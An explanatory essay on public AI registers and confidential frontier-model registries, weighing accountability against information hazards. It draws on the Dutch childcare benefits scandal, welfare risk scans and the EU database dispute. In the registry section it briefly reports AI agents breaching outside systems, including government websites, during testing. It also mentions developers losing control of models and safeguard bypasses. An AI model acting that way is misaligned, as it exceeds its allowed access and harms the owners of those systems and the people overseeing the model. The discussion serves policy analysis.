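# Public registers of deployed AI systems and the risk of disclosing dangerous capabilities

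## What an AI register records and what could be dangerous to publish

An AI register is a maintained list of AI systems, models or uses that records the same set of facts about each. Some governments call theirs a registry or an inventory. Each item on the list is an entry, and a field is a question that the entry has to cover, such as what the system is for or which body is responsible for it. Many existing registers cover software that governments use in their own work, for example to choose which benefit claims to check or to run a chatbot on a council website.

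Supporters want these registers to be public so that people can hold someone responsible for a system, investigators can trace a failure to its source and researchers can study how the technology spreads. But fraudsters, hackers and people trying to build weapons can read a public register too. The risk depends on what kind of thing the register lists and which details it records about each entry.

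### One entry, field by field

The Dutch Algorithm Register lists a tool that screens claims for unemployment benefit. The Employee Insurance Agency (UWV) uses it to look for claimants who may have lost their job through their own fault, which would disqualify them. The entry, *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment*, opens with administrative fields: the tool's name, its theme (social security and work), a start date of August 2022, a contact page and a status ("in use"). UWV classifies the scan as an "impactful algorithm". According to the Dutch government's *About algorithms*, that category includes algorithms that have legal consequences for people or that lead the government to classify people. The entry also lists two assessments that UWV carried out, one on data protection and one on ethics.

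On human intervention, UWV states that an employee assesses the claim and decides what to do next, so the scan never determines whether someone gets the benefit. On risk management, it explains that it mixes randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones so that staff cannot tell which claims the scan picked. It puts the random share at 30%. It also says the scan uses no data on origin, gender or age, and nothing from social media.

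UWV withholds some information in the data field. It names three types of data (earlier claims and benefits, employment history, and details of the current claim) and gives examples, such as how long the claimant's longest job lasted. It says it does not disclose all the data and behavioural characteristics because disclosure could affect the outcome of the scan. A claimant who reads the entry learns that her employment history counts, but not how heavily, or what else does. UWV also withholds part of the data list in a newer entry, *Risk-oriented prioritisation*, for a tool that has helped it sort reports of possible rule-breaking since November 2025.

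UWV had set out its reasons more fully in December 2023, when it ruled on a request for documents about its algorithms under the Dutch open government act. In that decision, *Besluit Woo-verzoek inzake algoritmes, GEB en code books* (2023), the agency blacked out the passages on the variables behind its risk scans. It argued that the scans rely on a limited set of variables about individual conduct, so publishing the variables and their weights would help people who knowingly break the rules to escape checks, which it called, in English, "gaming the system". UWV was predicting this and cited no case in which a claimant had done it.

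Rotterdam has been more open about a model it has switched off. From 2017 until early 2022, the city scored welfare recipients between 0 and 1 on the chance that their payments were unlawful, and invited those with the highest scores to an interview. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients* gives the legal basis and the two internal databases that fed the model. The city also admits there that it could not rule out that the model used information related to nationality or origin, such as language skills, and that it stopped work on a replacement. Because the model no longer runs, this admission cannot help anyone game it.

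### Uses, products, models and agents

The provider of an AI system makes or sells it, and the deployer uses it. One organisation can be both. This distinction helps in comparing what different registers list.

The people best placed to exploit an entry about a government use, such as the UWV entry, are those the system assesses. The likely damage is local, such as a wrongful payment or a missed inspection. Many uses offer nothing to exploit. For example, a claimant gains nothing from knowing that an archive uses software to read handwriting.

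A provider may sell the same AI product to many deployers, so a flaw described in one entry may exist at every customer. If the register names those customers, an attacker can use it to find them. Providers also have competitors, which gives them another reason to disclose little.

A model is the trained component on which others build products. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because its possible uses are open-ended, describing it in a register carries different risks from describing UWV's scan, which can do only one thing. Nobody could learn to make a weapon from a description of the scan. An entry for a frontier model, however, could include capability information, meaning what a system can do, how well, and under what conditions. If that included test results on, say, help with growing a pathogen, a would-be attacker could learn from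 the entry which model to try. The victims could be people who have never dealt with the provider or the deployer.

An autonomous agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. To hold someone responsible for an agent, the public would want to know on whose behalf it acts and what it has permission to do. An attacker would want the same facts, since an agent with access to a payment account is worth hijacking. There is little established practice for documenting agents. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the Canadian government will have to work out how to do so as it comes to rely on them.

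### The main public registers

Registers are still uncommon. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on data up to September 2025 and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Governments in 35 of them used AI in at least one area, but only three reported a mandatory list of uses. Another ten kept lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

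The four registers in the table all cover government uses.

| Place | Year | Who must file | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2020 | Federal agencies, under Executive Order 13960 | Each agency's inventory of its AI use cases, plus overview data |
| United Kingdom | 2021 (first standard); mandatory in phases from March 2024 | Central government departments, and arm's-length bodies that deal with the public | A short summary and a more detailed record for each tool |
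| Netherlands | December 2022 | National and municipal bodies publish entries; parliament has asked each ministry for a plan to list its high-risk and impactful algorithms | A searchable entry with purpose, data, human role and risk management |
| Canada | November 2025 | Federal institutions, which checked the existing data behind the first version | Name, purpose, developer, vendor, status, data sources and use of personal data |

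The UK Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) gives the British starting date, and its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives the timing of the later duty. That duty covers only tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that interact directly with the public, according to the UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). Scotland has a separate register, which was voluntary when ITPro's *Scottish public sector organizations will need to register AI projects* reported a plan to phase in mandatory filing.

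The Dutch register opened with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to the Dutch government. The request to the ministries appears in *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), a letter from the social affairs minister to parliament.

Canada's register has a broader scope. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in it from 42 departments and agencies, ranging from early projects to tools in daily operation. The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

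A register can be open to the public even if its underlying data is not released as a dataset. For China and India, Das and Guha found lookup pages that anyone can search, but no official dataset.

### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for the dangers of publication comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm or help someone to do it. Bostrom set aside false information, though it can also do damage. Three of his categories of information hazard apply directly to registers.

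A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In a register, the equivalent would be the exact wording of a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous to spread even without the details needed to carry it out. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, for example, may be enough for a developer who can work out the rest. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody will copy it. A register entry could create this hazard by reporting that a model had completed a dangerous task, even if the provider withheld the method.

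An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work, so anyone who points to a few especially potent ones shortens the search. Registers fit this category unusually well because they exist to make searching easier. Suppose fifty providers have each published their safety test scores in a separate document. A register that copied the scores into one sortable column would disclose nothing new but would save a malicious reader a good deal of work.

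Withholding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. A register entry with one field marked "withheld" and every other field filled in could prompt the same inference.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards but deliberately left open how common or serious they are, and how they compare with the benefits of information. Placing a register field in one of his categories therefore means that harm is possible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

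### Gaming, attacks, trade secrets and competition

Bostrom's definition covers nearly everything that a provider or deployer might prefer to keep quiet. Four narrower problems are worth treating separately because different people gain and lose from each.

Gaming a system means changing one's behaviour or data to get a better result than one deserves. The person gives the system misleading information without altering its software. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a guide for officials who write register entries, gives the example of a user who changes their behaviour to avoid triggering a fraud warning. The guide recommends care over how much detail to give on technical design and data. An explanation of how the tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to publish.

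An attack on the listed system targets its software or the people who run it. The UK Government advises officials to list a team email address instead of a named person's, which makes targeted phishing messages harder to write. It is otherwise fairly relaxed about this risk, arguing that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and that if the modest facts in an entry are enough to endanger a tool, the tool very probably has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway. This argument is persuasive for flaws that someone can fix, but weaker for those with no fix yet.

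Losing trade secrets hurts the provider because another firm can use them to weaken its position, which Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. The UK Government says that it asks only for general information in its register fields, and that this should not expose a supplier's intellectual property.

A leak that costs a provider profit can also speed up its competitors, which may do much wider and greater harm. In Bostrom's military example, a country far ahead in weapons technology may gain little from continuing to race, because its discoveries leak, its rivals copy them, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. The similar worry for frontier models is that a register entry revealing how a provider achieved an advance would help every rival catch up and leave everyone less time to make the technology safe.

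### Three groups of fields

Das and Guha matched the questions in 17 inventories and derived 23 shared fields. Such fields fall into three groups, based on what a hostile reader could do with them.

Identity fields cover what the system is, who provides and deploys it, and where it is used. They include its name, vendor, contact address, dates and status. Every inventory that Das and Guha compared records the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. These facts help an attacker mainly by confirming that a target exists, which is usually little help. However, Scassa points out that disclosing which systems guard against cyberattacks or serve national security may be against the public interest.

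Use and oversight fields cover the purpose, the data, the role of staff, the legal basis and how to appeal. These are the fields that a person who receives an unfavourable decision needs most, but some are rare. Only the United States has a field for appeals, and only France and the Netherlands have one for the legal basis. The main risk is that people will game the system, and it depends heavily on how much detail an entry gives. A claimant who reads "employment history" in UWV's entry learns roughly what the agency looks at. The full list of variables with their weights would show her which answers to change, so a data field with that much detail belongs with the most sensitive group.

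The capability and weakness group holds test results, error rates, known flaws and security measures. For a benefits scan, these fields could help people game or attack the system. For a frontier model, they could also include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and Bostrom's data, idea and attention hazards are most serious for those results. Government registers collect little of this information so far. Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the Dutch and American inventories, and one for external evaluation only in the French and American ones. Canada's register has a "capabilities" field, but it holds a brief description of what the system does.

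In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a register that would also cover how each model was trained, its success metrics, the steps taken against bias, and the privacy and security measures. The second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that the draft was on schedule.

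## The case for publishing register entries by default

Supporters of default publication want anyone to be able to read a register entry, and officials to justify whatever they leave out. Their argument starts from human decisions, where democratic governments already accept that the public may see what officials do, ask for the reasons and object. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020) extended that rule to software. The white paper accompanied the registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in September 2020, the first by any city. Van de Fliert worked for Amsterdam and Rautio for Helsinki. Haataja ran Saidot, the company whose platform hosts both registers, so she had a commercial interest in the idea.

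AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, had called for public registers of government systems in *Our response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* before Haataja and colleagues proposed them. The city registers started small. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing its library collection. Amsterdam's entries included automated parking control and a model that estimates whether someone is renting out a home to tourists illegally. Haataja and colleagues called a register "not a solution in itself" to harmful algorithms, but thought it a necessary foundation.

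### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a standard example of what can go wrong when outsiders cannot examine a system. The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so families sometimes have to pay money back. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff checked.

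In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later reconstructed how the model worked. The office trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score.

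One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, but the model had no indicator for that. The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, saying it no longer helped to predict errors.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the office suspended payments to the families the model selected while it investigated them. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received. If the debt exceeded €3,000, the office automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, which barred the parents from repaying in instalments. Some families lost their homes. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims of the wider scandal, which had brought down the Dutch cabinet that January.

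Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International found that journalists, politicians and oversight bodies also could not get meaningful information about the model, or even about its existence. After a tip-off in April 2017, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, questioned the tax authority, which replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that this reply was partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), eight years after the model went into use.

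If the tax authority had published an entry in 2013 with the fields that the Dutch register has today, readers would have learned that the model existed, who ran it and that staff made the final decision. The data field would have mattered most, because if it had listed Dutch citizenship, a lawyer or an anti-discrimination group could have challenged the model years before the regulator did. But the tax authority would have written the entry itself, and it had given its own regulator an incomplete answer to a direct question. It might also have withheld part of the list, as UWV does now. Still, publishing a false entry is riskier than keeping it internal, because more people could notice it.

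Much of the harm had little to do with the risk model, and a register entry for the model would not have covered it. The €3,000 rule was office policy. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which, as Amnesty International points out, gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a second discriminatory practice in the office's work on organised fraud, where staff queried databases for applicants' nationalities.

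### What publication adds to filing

The childcare case best supports the claim that people cannot contest a system they do not know exists. Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), a study of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, treats knowing that a system exists as a precondition for everything else. Here, giving a regulator a confidential list is a poor substitute for publication, because the claimant still doesn't know about the system unless the agency writes to her. The regulator could act on her behalf if it had the staff and the powers, but many countries have no body to do so. Adams and colleagues found independent AI oversight bodies in only 28 of the 135 countries they assessed.

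Once people know about a system, they need someone to hold to account. Haataja and colleagues want each entry to name the responsible organisation and department, with contact details and any outside suppliers. They also want it to say whether different people are responsible for the system and for its technical development. A complainant would then know whom to contact, though whether anything comes of the complaint depends on courts, regulators and elected councils. Public access to these details is convenient but not strictly necessary, since a regulator could hold the names and forward complaints.

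If every agency has to fill in the same fields, outsiders can compare systems and find out which suppliers serve several cities, or how many agencies have assessed the effect of their systems on human rights. Haataja and colleagues also expected governments to read one another's registers, for example to find a chatbot supplier. A regulator could make most of these comparisons in private, perhaps with better data. The argument for publishing the entries is that outsiders will ask questions that the regulator has not thought of or would rather avoid.

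Supporters also expect a register to make officials more careful before anyone reads it. Haataja and colleagues observed that many government algorithms had no proper documentation, or none that anyone beyond the development team could see. To fill in an entry, officials have to write down what they decided, what they assumed and which risks they found. Nieuwenhuizen's research on Dutch registers, reported in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), offers some evidence that this works. She found that registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", a phrase also quoted in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026).

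Officials would have to fill in the same form for a confidential registry, so much of this benefit does not depend on publication. Publication adds the prospect of embarrassment. Public officials told the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership that concern for their agencies' reputations had encouraged them to publish how they were carrying out their commitments. This suggests that outside attention matters, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not compare officials who filed publicly with those who filed confidentially.

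Another aim of the white paper, letting residents comment on AI projects early enough to change them, does require a public register. At launch, however, the two city registers listed only systems that were already in use or being piloted. Registering systems before deployment would give residents more influence, and several later proposals include this step.

Supporters differ on who the readers will be. The white paper addressed every citizen and recommended descriptions that required no technical training. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers were designed for critical readers from civil society, while France used plain-language audio-visual explanations to reach the people affected. De Troya and colleagues describe a more recent proposal to write for intermediaries such as oversight authorities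 and watchdog groups, who have the expertise to act on what they read. This makes the argument easier to defend, because it holds even if few benefit claimants ever open the register, provided that the people who represent them do.

### What supporters would still keep back

A register can publish entries by default and still withhold some details. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership accept that there are sometimes convincing reasons to withhold information, such as details of how a system recognises fraud. They object to "broad and unsubstantiated claims" that disclosure will create security risks. They cite New York City's POST Act, which requires disclosures about the city's surveillance systems. While the city council was considering the law, experts testified that the disclosures would be useful to the public but nowhere near detailed enough to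 help anyone game a system, though this was a prediction, as was UWV's warning about gaming.

Supporters have worked out how to handle some sensitive material. Haataja and colleagues want governments to consider publishing source code or, failing that, to make it available to independent auditors. They would deal with suppliers' trade secrets by writing more openness into new contracts. AlgorithmWatch's *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023) proposes that when privacy prevents full publication of an impact assessment's results, the deployer should give them to the national supervisory authority and the public entry should name that authority. Readers would then know that the assessment exists and who has it. According to Peljto and colleagues, a survey of 34 registers in the EU similarly recommended requiring agencies to explain missing information instead of leaving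 fields blank.

Most of what these groups ask for falls under identity, use and oversight. None of them asks for the results of tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models, since they were writing about benefit checks, policing and similar uses. Some of their requests do, however, conflict with the aim of preventing people from gaming the systems. AlgorithmWatch wants deployers to explain what a system optimises for and the "relevance of the different parameters". For a fraud scan, that comes close to the list of variables and weights that UWV refuses to release.

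### The dispute over the EU database

Civil society groups pushed to include default publication in the EU's AI Act. Under the draft Act, providers would list high-risk AI systems in a public database. AlgorithmWatch and four allied groups objected that this list would omit what people most need to know. A system's effects depend on where and how someone uses it, and a database of products would not tell a job applicant which employers had bought them. The groups wanted deployers to register each high-risk use before it began, and public authorities to register every use of AI, regardless of risk. Amnesty International (2023) backed a similar demand during the final negotiations.

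The Act relies heavily on providers and deployers to assess their own compliance, and AlgorithmWatch also argued that making the database public would provide an outside check. This argument is stronger if regulators lack the staff to inspect systems thoroughly.

The adopted Act requires public authorities to register their uses of high-risk systems, but generally does not require this of private deployers. Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. A wrong decision in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

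The next dispute was over exemptions. A provider whose system appears on the Act's list of high-risk uses may decide that it poses no significant risk, which frees it from the high-risk obligations. It must still enter that decision in the database. The European Commission proposed to drop this requirement, and about 50 organisations signed an open letter against the change, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. According to the letter, regulators would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and so could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. It adds that the public would not know which companies they were, so the people affected could not challenge an exemption. A confidential filing would be enough for regulators, but the people affected would need a public one.

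Access Now countered with the Commission's own estimate that the savings would be at most two and a half hours of work, or €100 per company. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, these providers must still register, though with less information. The database is still untested in practice because the Commission has postponed it, as Henning (2026) reports in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*.

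### What outsiders found with deeper access

Supporters say that openness lets outsiders find problems that officials have missed or ignored. Two investigations of Dutch welfare models support this, but the investigators had far more information than a register entry provides.

In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired examined Rotterdam's discontinued welfare model. The city gave the reporters its code and list of variables, and handed over the trained model when they raised the possibility of going to court. They also obtained the training data on 12,707 past investigations. The model combined 315 inputs in 500 decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no tests). The reporters measured what each characteristic contributed by changing one at a time and recalculating the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking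 poor Dutch each raised a person's score. The model was little better than random selection at finding people who had broken the rules.

Rotterdam's admission about language skills in its own register entry gives readers grounds to suspect discrimination. But they cannot tell from the entry how much a language test added to anyone's score, or that the model was barely worth using. The reporters needed the model and its data to establish both.

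*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems. The city gave the reporters extensive access to the project. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and deliberately left out gender and nationality. In early tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

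Haataja and colleagues recommend that registers include a field on how the deployer tests for unfair bias. If Amsterdam had filled it in just before the pilot, it could truthfully have reported that it had found a bias and reduced it. Within months that entry would have been misleading, unless the city had updated it with the pilot results.

An entry can still give outsiders a starting point for identifying a system's risks. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city's register entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. They worked through it with eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The entry covered the data, the legal basis, the caseworkers' role and the complaints procedure. The participants combined this information with their own knowledge and identified dangers that the entry alone would not have revealed,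 including that the tool's performance could gradually deteriorate and that claimants might be unable to contest wrong decisions.

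## The case for a confidential registry with a public lookup

Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to infer a welfare tool's unlisted weaknesses from its register entry. A hostile reader could use a frontier model's entry in the same way to learn something far more dangerous. Under one proposal, developers would give the government a detailed file on each model, and the public could look up only whether a model is registered.

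*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential registry. At the time, governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them about models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The article discloses that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a full design. Hadfield co-wrote that paper, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

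Both proposals cover models, not the individual uses that the Dutch and British registers list, so a benefit claimant could not find out about UWV's scan from such a registry. A country could therefore have both kinds of register, and the dispute with supporters of default publication is mainly about frontier models.

### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to cover the next generation of frontier models and exclude everything released before 2024. Tests of dangerous abilities were still unreliable, so they used the resources that go into a model as a rough guide to what it can do. Developers would have to register any model that met at least one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) in training, 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, or 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) used while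 running. For models that specialise in sensitive areas such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, the computing threshold drops to 10²³ operations. Governments would have to keep revising these figures, because training keeps getting more efficient and later models will do more with the same computing power.

Developers would register a model before the public gets access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, which would give officials more time, but developers could not yet report test results, and many experimental models are never released. They conceded that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. This gap looks more serious now that AI companies have disclosed new incidents in which agents breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing, as Lau, Frame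 and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If one of those agents ran on an unreleased model, a registry with the later deadline would have had no entry for that model.

The entries would be much more detailed than those in the Dutch or Canadian register. Each would give the developer's legal identity and contact details, the model's size and basic design, the computing power and data used in training, and whether outsiders can download the model. The developer would also describe how it protects the model from theft and watches for misuse after release. It would report any successful attempts to get past the model's safeguards and the results of any safety tests it had run, if possible for each test question. It would have to check or update the entry twice a year.

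Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any safety standard. McKernon and colleagues thought testing methods were too immature to make compulsory and wanted to keep the burden on developers low. A developer that had never tested its model for dangerous abilities could therefore register it without reporting any dangerous abilities.

### How buyers would enforce registration

Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. A company that wanted to build a product on a model would first have to check that the model was registered, much as a pharmacy has to check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. McKernon and colleagues made this duty the main means of enforcement, backed by fines on developers that could be a percentage of annual turnover. They expected the duty to work best between businesses and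 saw little point in prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot.

The duty needs fewer inspectors than direct enforcement, since each buyer does some of the checking. It could also put pressure on a foreign developer that a national regulator would struggle to fine, because its customers would be breaking the law by using an unregistered model. Hadfield and colleagues proposed removal from the registry as the minimum penalty for deceptive filings, and the duty would make that a serious punishment. Officials could take a model off the market by removing it from the registry, which would give them some of the power of a licensing authority, although McKernon and colleagues advised against licensing.

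Buyers need a way to check whether a developer has registered a model, so McKernon and colleagues proposed a website where anyone could look it up. Each model would have a unique identifier, and developers could display an official certificate or logo. Only approved officials would have access to the other information in the registry.

A buyer who searched for a model and found nothing could not tell whether it was illegal to use or too small to need registering, because its size and computing power are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to solve this by guaranteeing to large customers that a model was either registered or exempt. This should work where there is a sales contract, but a company that downloads a model for free may have nobody to give it a guarantee.

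A successful search could mislead people too. It would show that the developer had filed the required information, but some customers would probably take an official logo to mean that the government considered the model safe.

### What the public would not see

McKernon and colleagues describe four kinds of harm that a public registry could cause. The least controversial is that listing the locations of data centres, or naming the people with access to a model and its training data, could make those places and people targets for sabotage, violence or theft. Publishing engineers' names would also bring the public little benefit.

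Details of a model's design could help competitors, or help someone without the necessary safety knowledge build a similar model. McKernon and colleagues count the model's size, algorithms, training data and computing power among these details. Secrecy protects some of them less than others, because outsiders can already estimate or measure them. McKernon and colleagues set their own thresholds using public estimates of the computing power behind Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the training data behind Meta's Llama 3.1, and anyone who downloads a model can measure its size. Training methods are harder to work out from outside.

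The most serious concern is that the results of capability tests and risk assessments could show malicious readers how to get dangerous help from a model, bypass its safeguards or exploit its security flaws. Keeping these results secret also harms the public most, because they are the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous. The risk must depend on how much detail is published, since a statement that a developer tested whether a model could help with biological weapons reveals far less than the test questions and the model's answers.

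The last worry is racing. If developers could see how close their rivals were to some milestone, they might neglect safety to get there first. But secrecy could have the same effect on a developer that overestimates its rivals' progress.

These arguments don't justify hiding every field. McKernon and colleagues themselves rate basic information about the developer as generally low-risk, and much of it is already public. The lookup would already reveal the names of the model and its developer, so including a release date and a contact address would add little risk. Hadfield and colleagues are more open to public disclosure and would protect trade secrets "as appropriate while sharing other information with the public".

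McKernon and colleagues also favored a confidential registry because they expected governments to be able to set it up faster. They thought it would attract less public scrutiny, avoid legal disputes over protected information and meet less resistance from AI companies. But less public scrutiny is a weakness in a system meant to hold companies to account. Confidentiality doesn't remove industry resistance either. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of a June 2026 draft bill objected to its audits and data-sharing requirements, among other demands on developers. Still, McKernon and colleagues proposed confidentiality only as the initial arrangement, so a government could publish more once the registry was running.

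### Precedents in drugs, chemicals and nuclear material

McKernon and colleagues point out that governments already run registries that are partly secret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets anyone look up a drug's basic information and approval status, but keeps proprietary details confidential. They base their proposed public lookup on this arrangement. However, a drug's approval means that the FDA has reviewed it, whereas an AI model's registration would mean only that its developer had filed the required information.

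The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The full composition and manufacturing process stay confidential. The public can see how a chemical is classified and labelled, which helps people use it safely. The AI equivalent would be a short public statement of a model's known dangers, but McKernon and colleagues' lookup would not include one.

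The closest precedent for near-total secrecy is the database in which the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks the world's nuclear material. Publishing the quantities and locations could help thieves and saboteurs, so only authorised staff and member states can see most of the information. Several governments can therefore examine the records, whereas only one could read a national AI registry unless that government shared the files with others, as McKernon and colleagues hoped it eventually would.

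### Whether outsiders could trust the registry

With a confidential registry, the public has to trust officials to notice false or missing information, and that trust can be misplaced. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the tax authority gave its regulator a partly wrong answer that stood for about two years. Journalists and rivals would have no chance to spot a wrong answer in a developer's confidential filing.

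Defenders of the design can reply that officials would see far more than any reader of a public register. They could, for example, compare a developer's summary with its individual test results and punish the developer for deception. This is a good reply if the agency has enough skilled staff and uses its powers, but the design includes no inspections at first. The US programme that registers laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent, uses inspections and background checks to confirm what the laboratories file.

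Employees could also help catch false filings, provided they have somewhere to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised a July 2026 bill in Congress for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A reporting channel matters more for a confidential registry than a public one, because outsiders cannot catch the false filings that employees don't report.

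Regulatory capture is a harder problem. An agency may come to serve the industry it oversees, especially if it depends on that industry for expertise. McKernon and colleagues wanted the government to run the registry itself, with little outsourcing. They cited the reliance on credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own planes. These cases are good reasons not to delegate checks to private companies, but they do not show that a government agency would stay independent.

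AI companies try to shape the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a draft federal bill that he judged much weaker than a rival proposal. Lobbying does not show that a company has captured its regulator, and the public could at least read this draft after it leaked. But if an agency were lenient with a company over a confidential filing, outsiders could not distinguish that leniency from a finding that nothing was wrong.

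One remedy is to give the files to several authorities. Under a June 2026 draft from two members of Congress, state attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information and help enforce the law. In a guide to the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". An attorney general from the opposing party would have a strong incentive to look for lapses by the federal regulator. But each extra recipient would also hold another copy that could be stolen.

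### The registry as a target

A confidential registry would collect in one place the information its designers consider too dangerous to publish. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments have a mixed record of protecting such information. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management by hackers based in China, which affected 22.1 million records. Physical security can fail too. A nun and two other pacifists once broke into a US site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and were inside for several hours.

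Without a registry, a thief could still try to steal most of this information from the companies, but breaking into one company would reveal only that company's secrets. A thief who broke into the registry could compare every frontier developer's test results, see which safeguards had failed and read how each company protects its models. This would be an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the thief would find the most useful facts already sorted.

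The best protection is to collect less. McKernon and colleagues chose not to ask for detailed hardware information, because storing it would create risks without an immediate benefit to the government. Hadfield and colleagues would leave the models and their training data with the developers, so nobody could steal a working model from the registry. The same reasoning could apply to the most dangerous test results, which officials could read at the company without taking a copy, although McKernon and colleagues would have developers file them with the registry.

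Strong security would help with whatever remains, but no government can rule out a breach. The case for a central store therefore depends on officials using what they collect, because a detailed file that nobody reads is just as risky to hold as one that is used and brings very little benefit.

### Federal reporting in the United States

The United States briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model exceeded this threshold. Developers also had to report how they protected certain models and what they had found in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order created no public list of models, and the reporting requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked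 it in January 2025.

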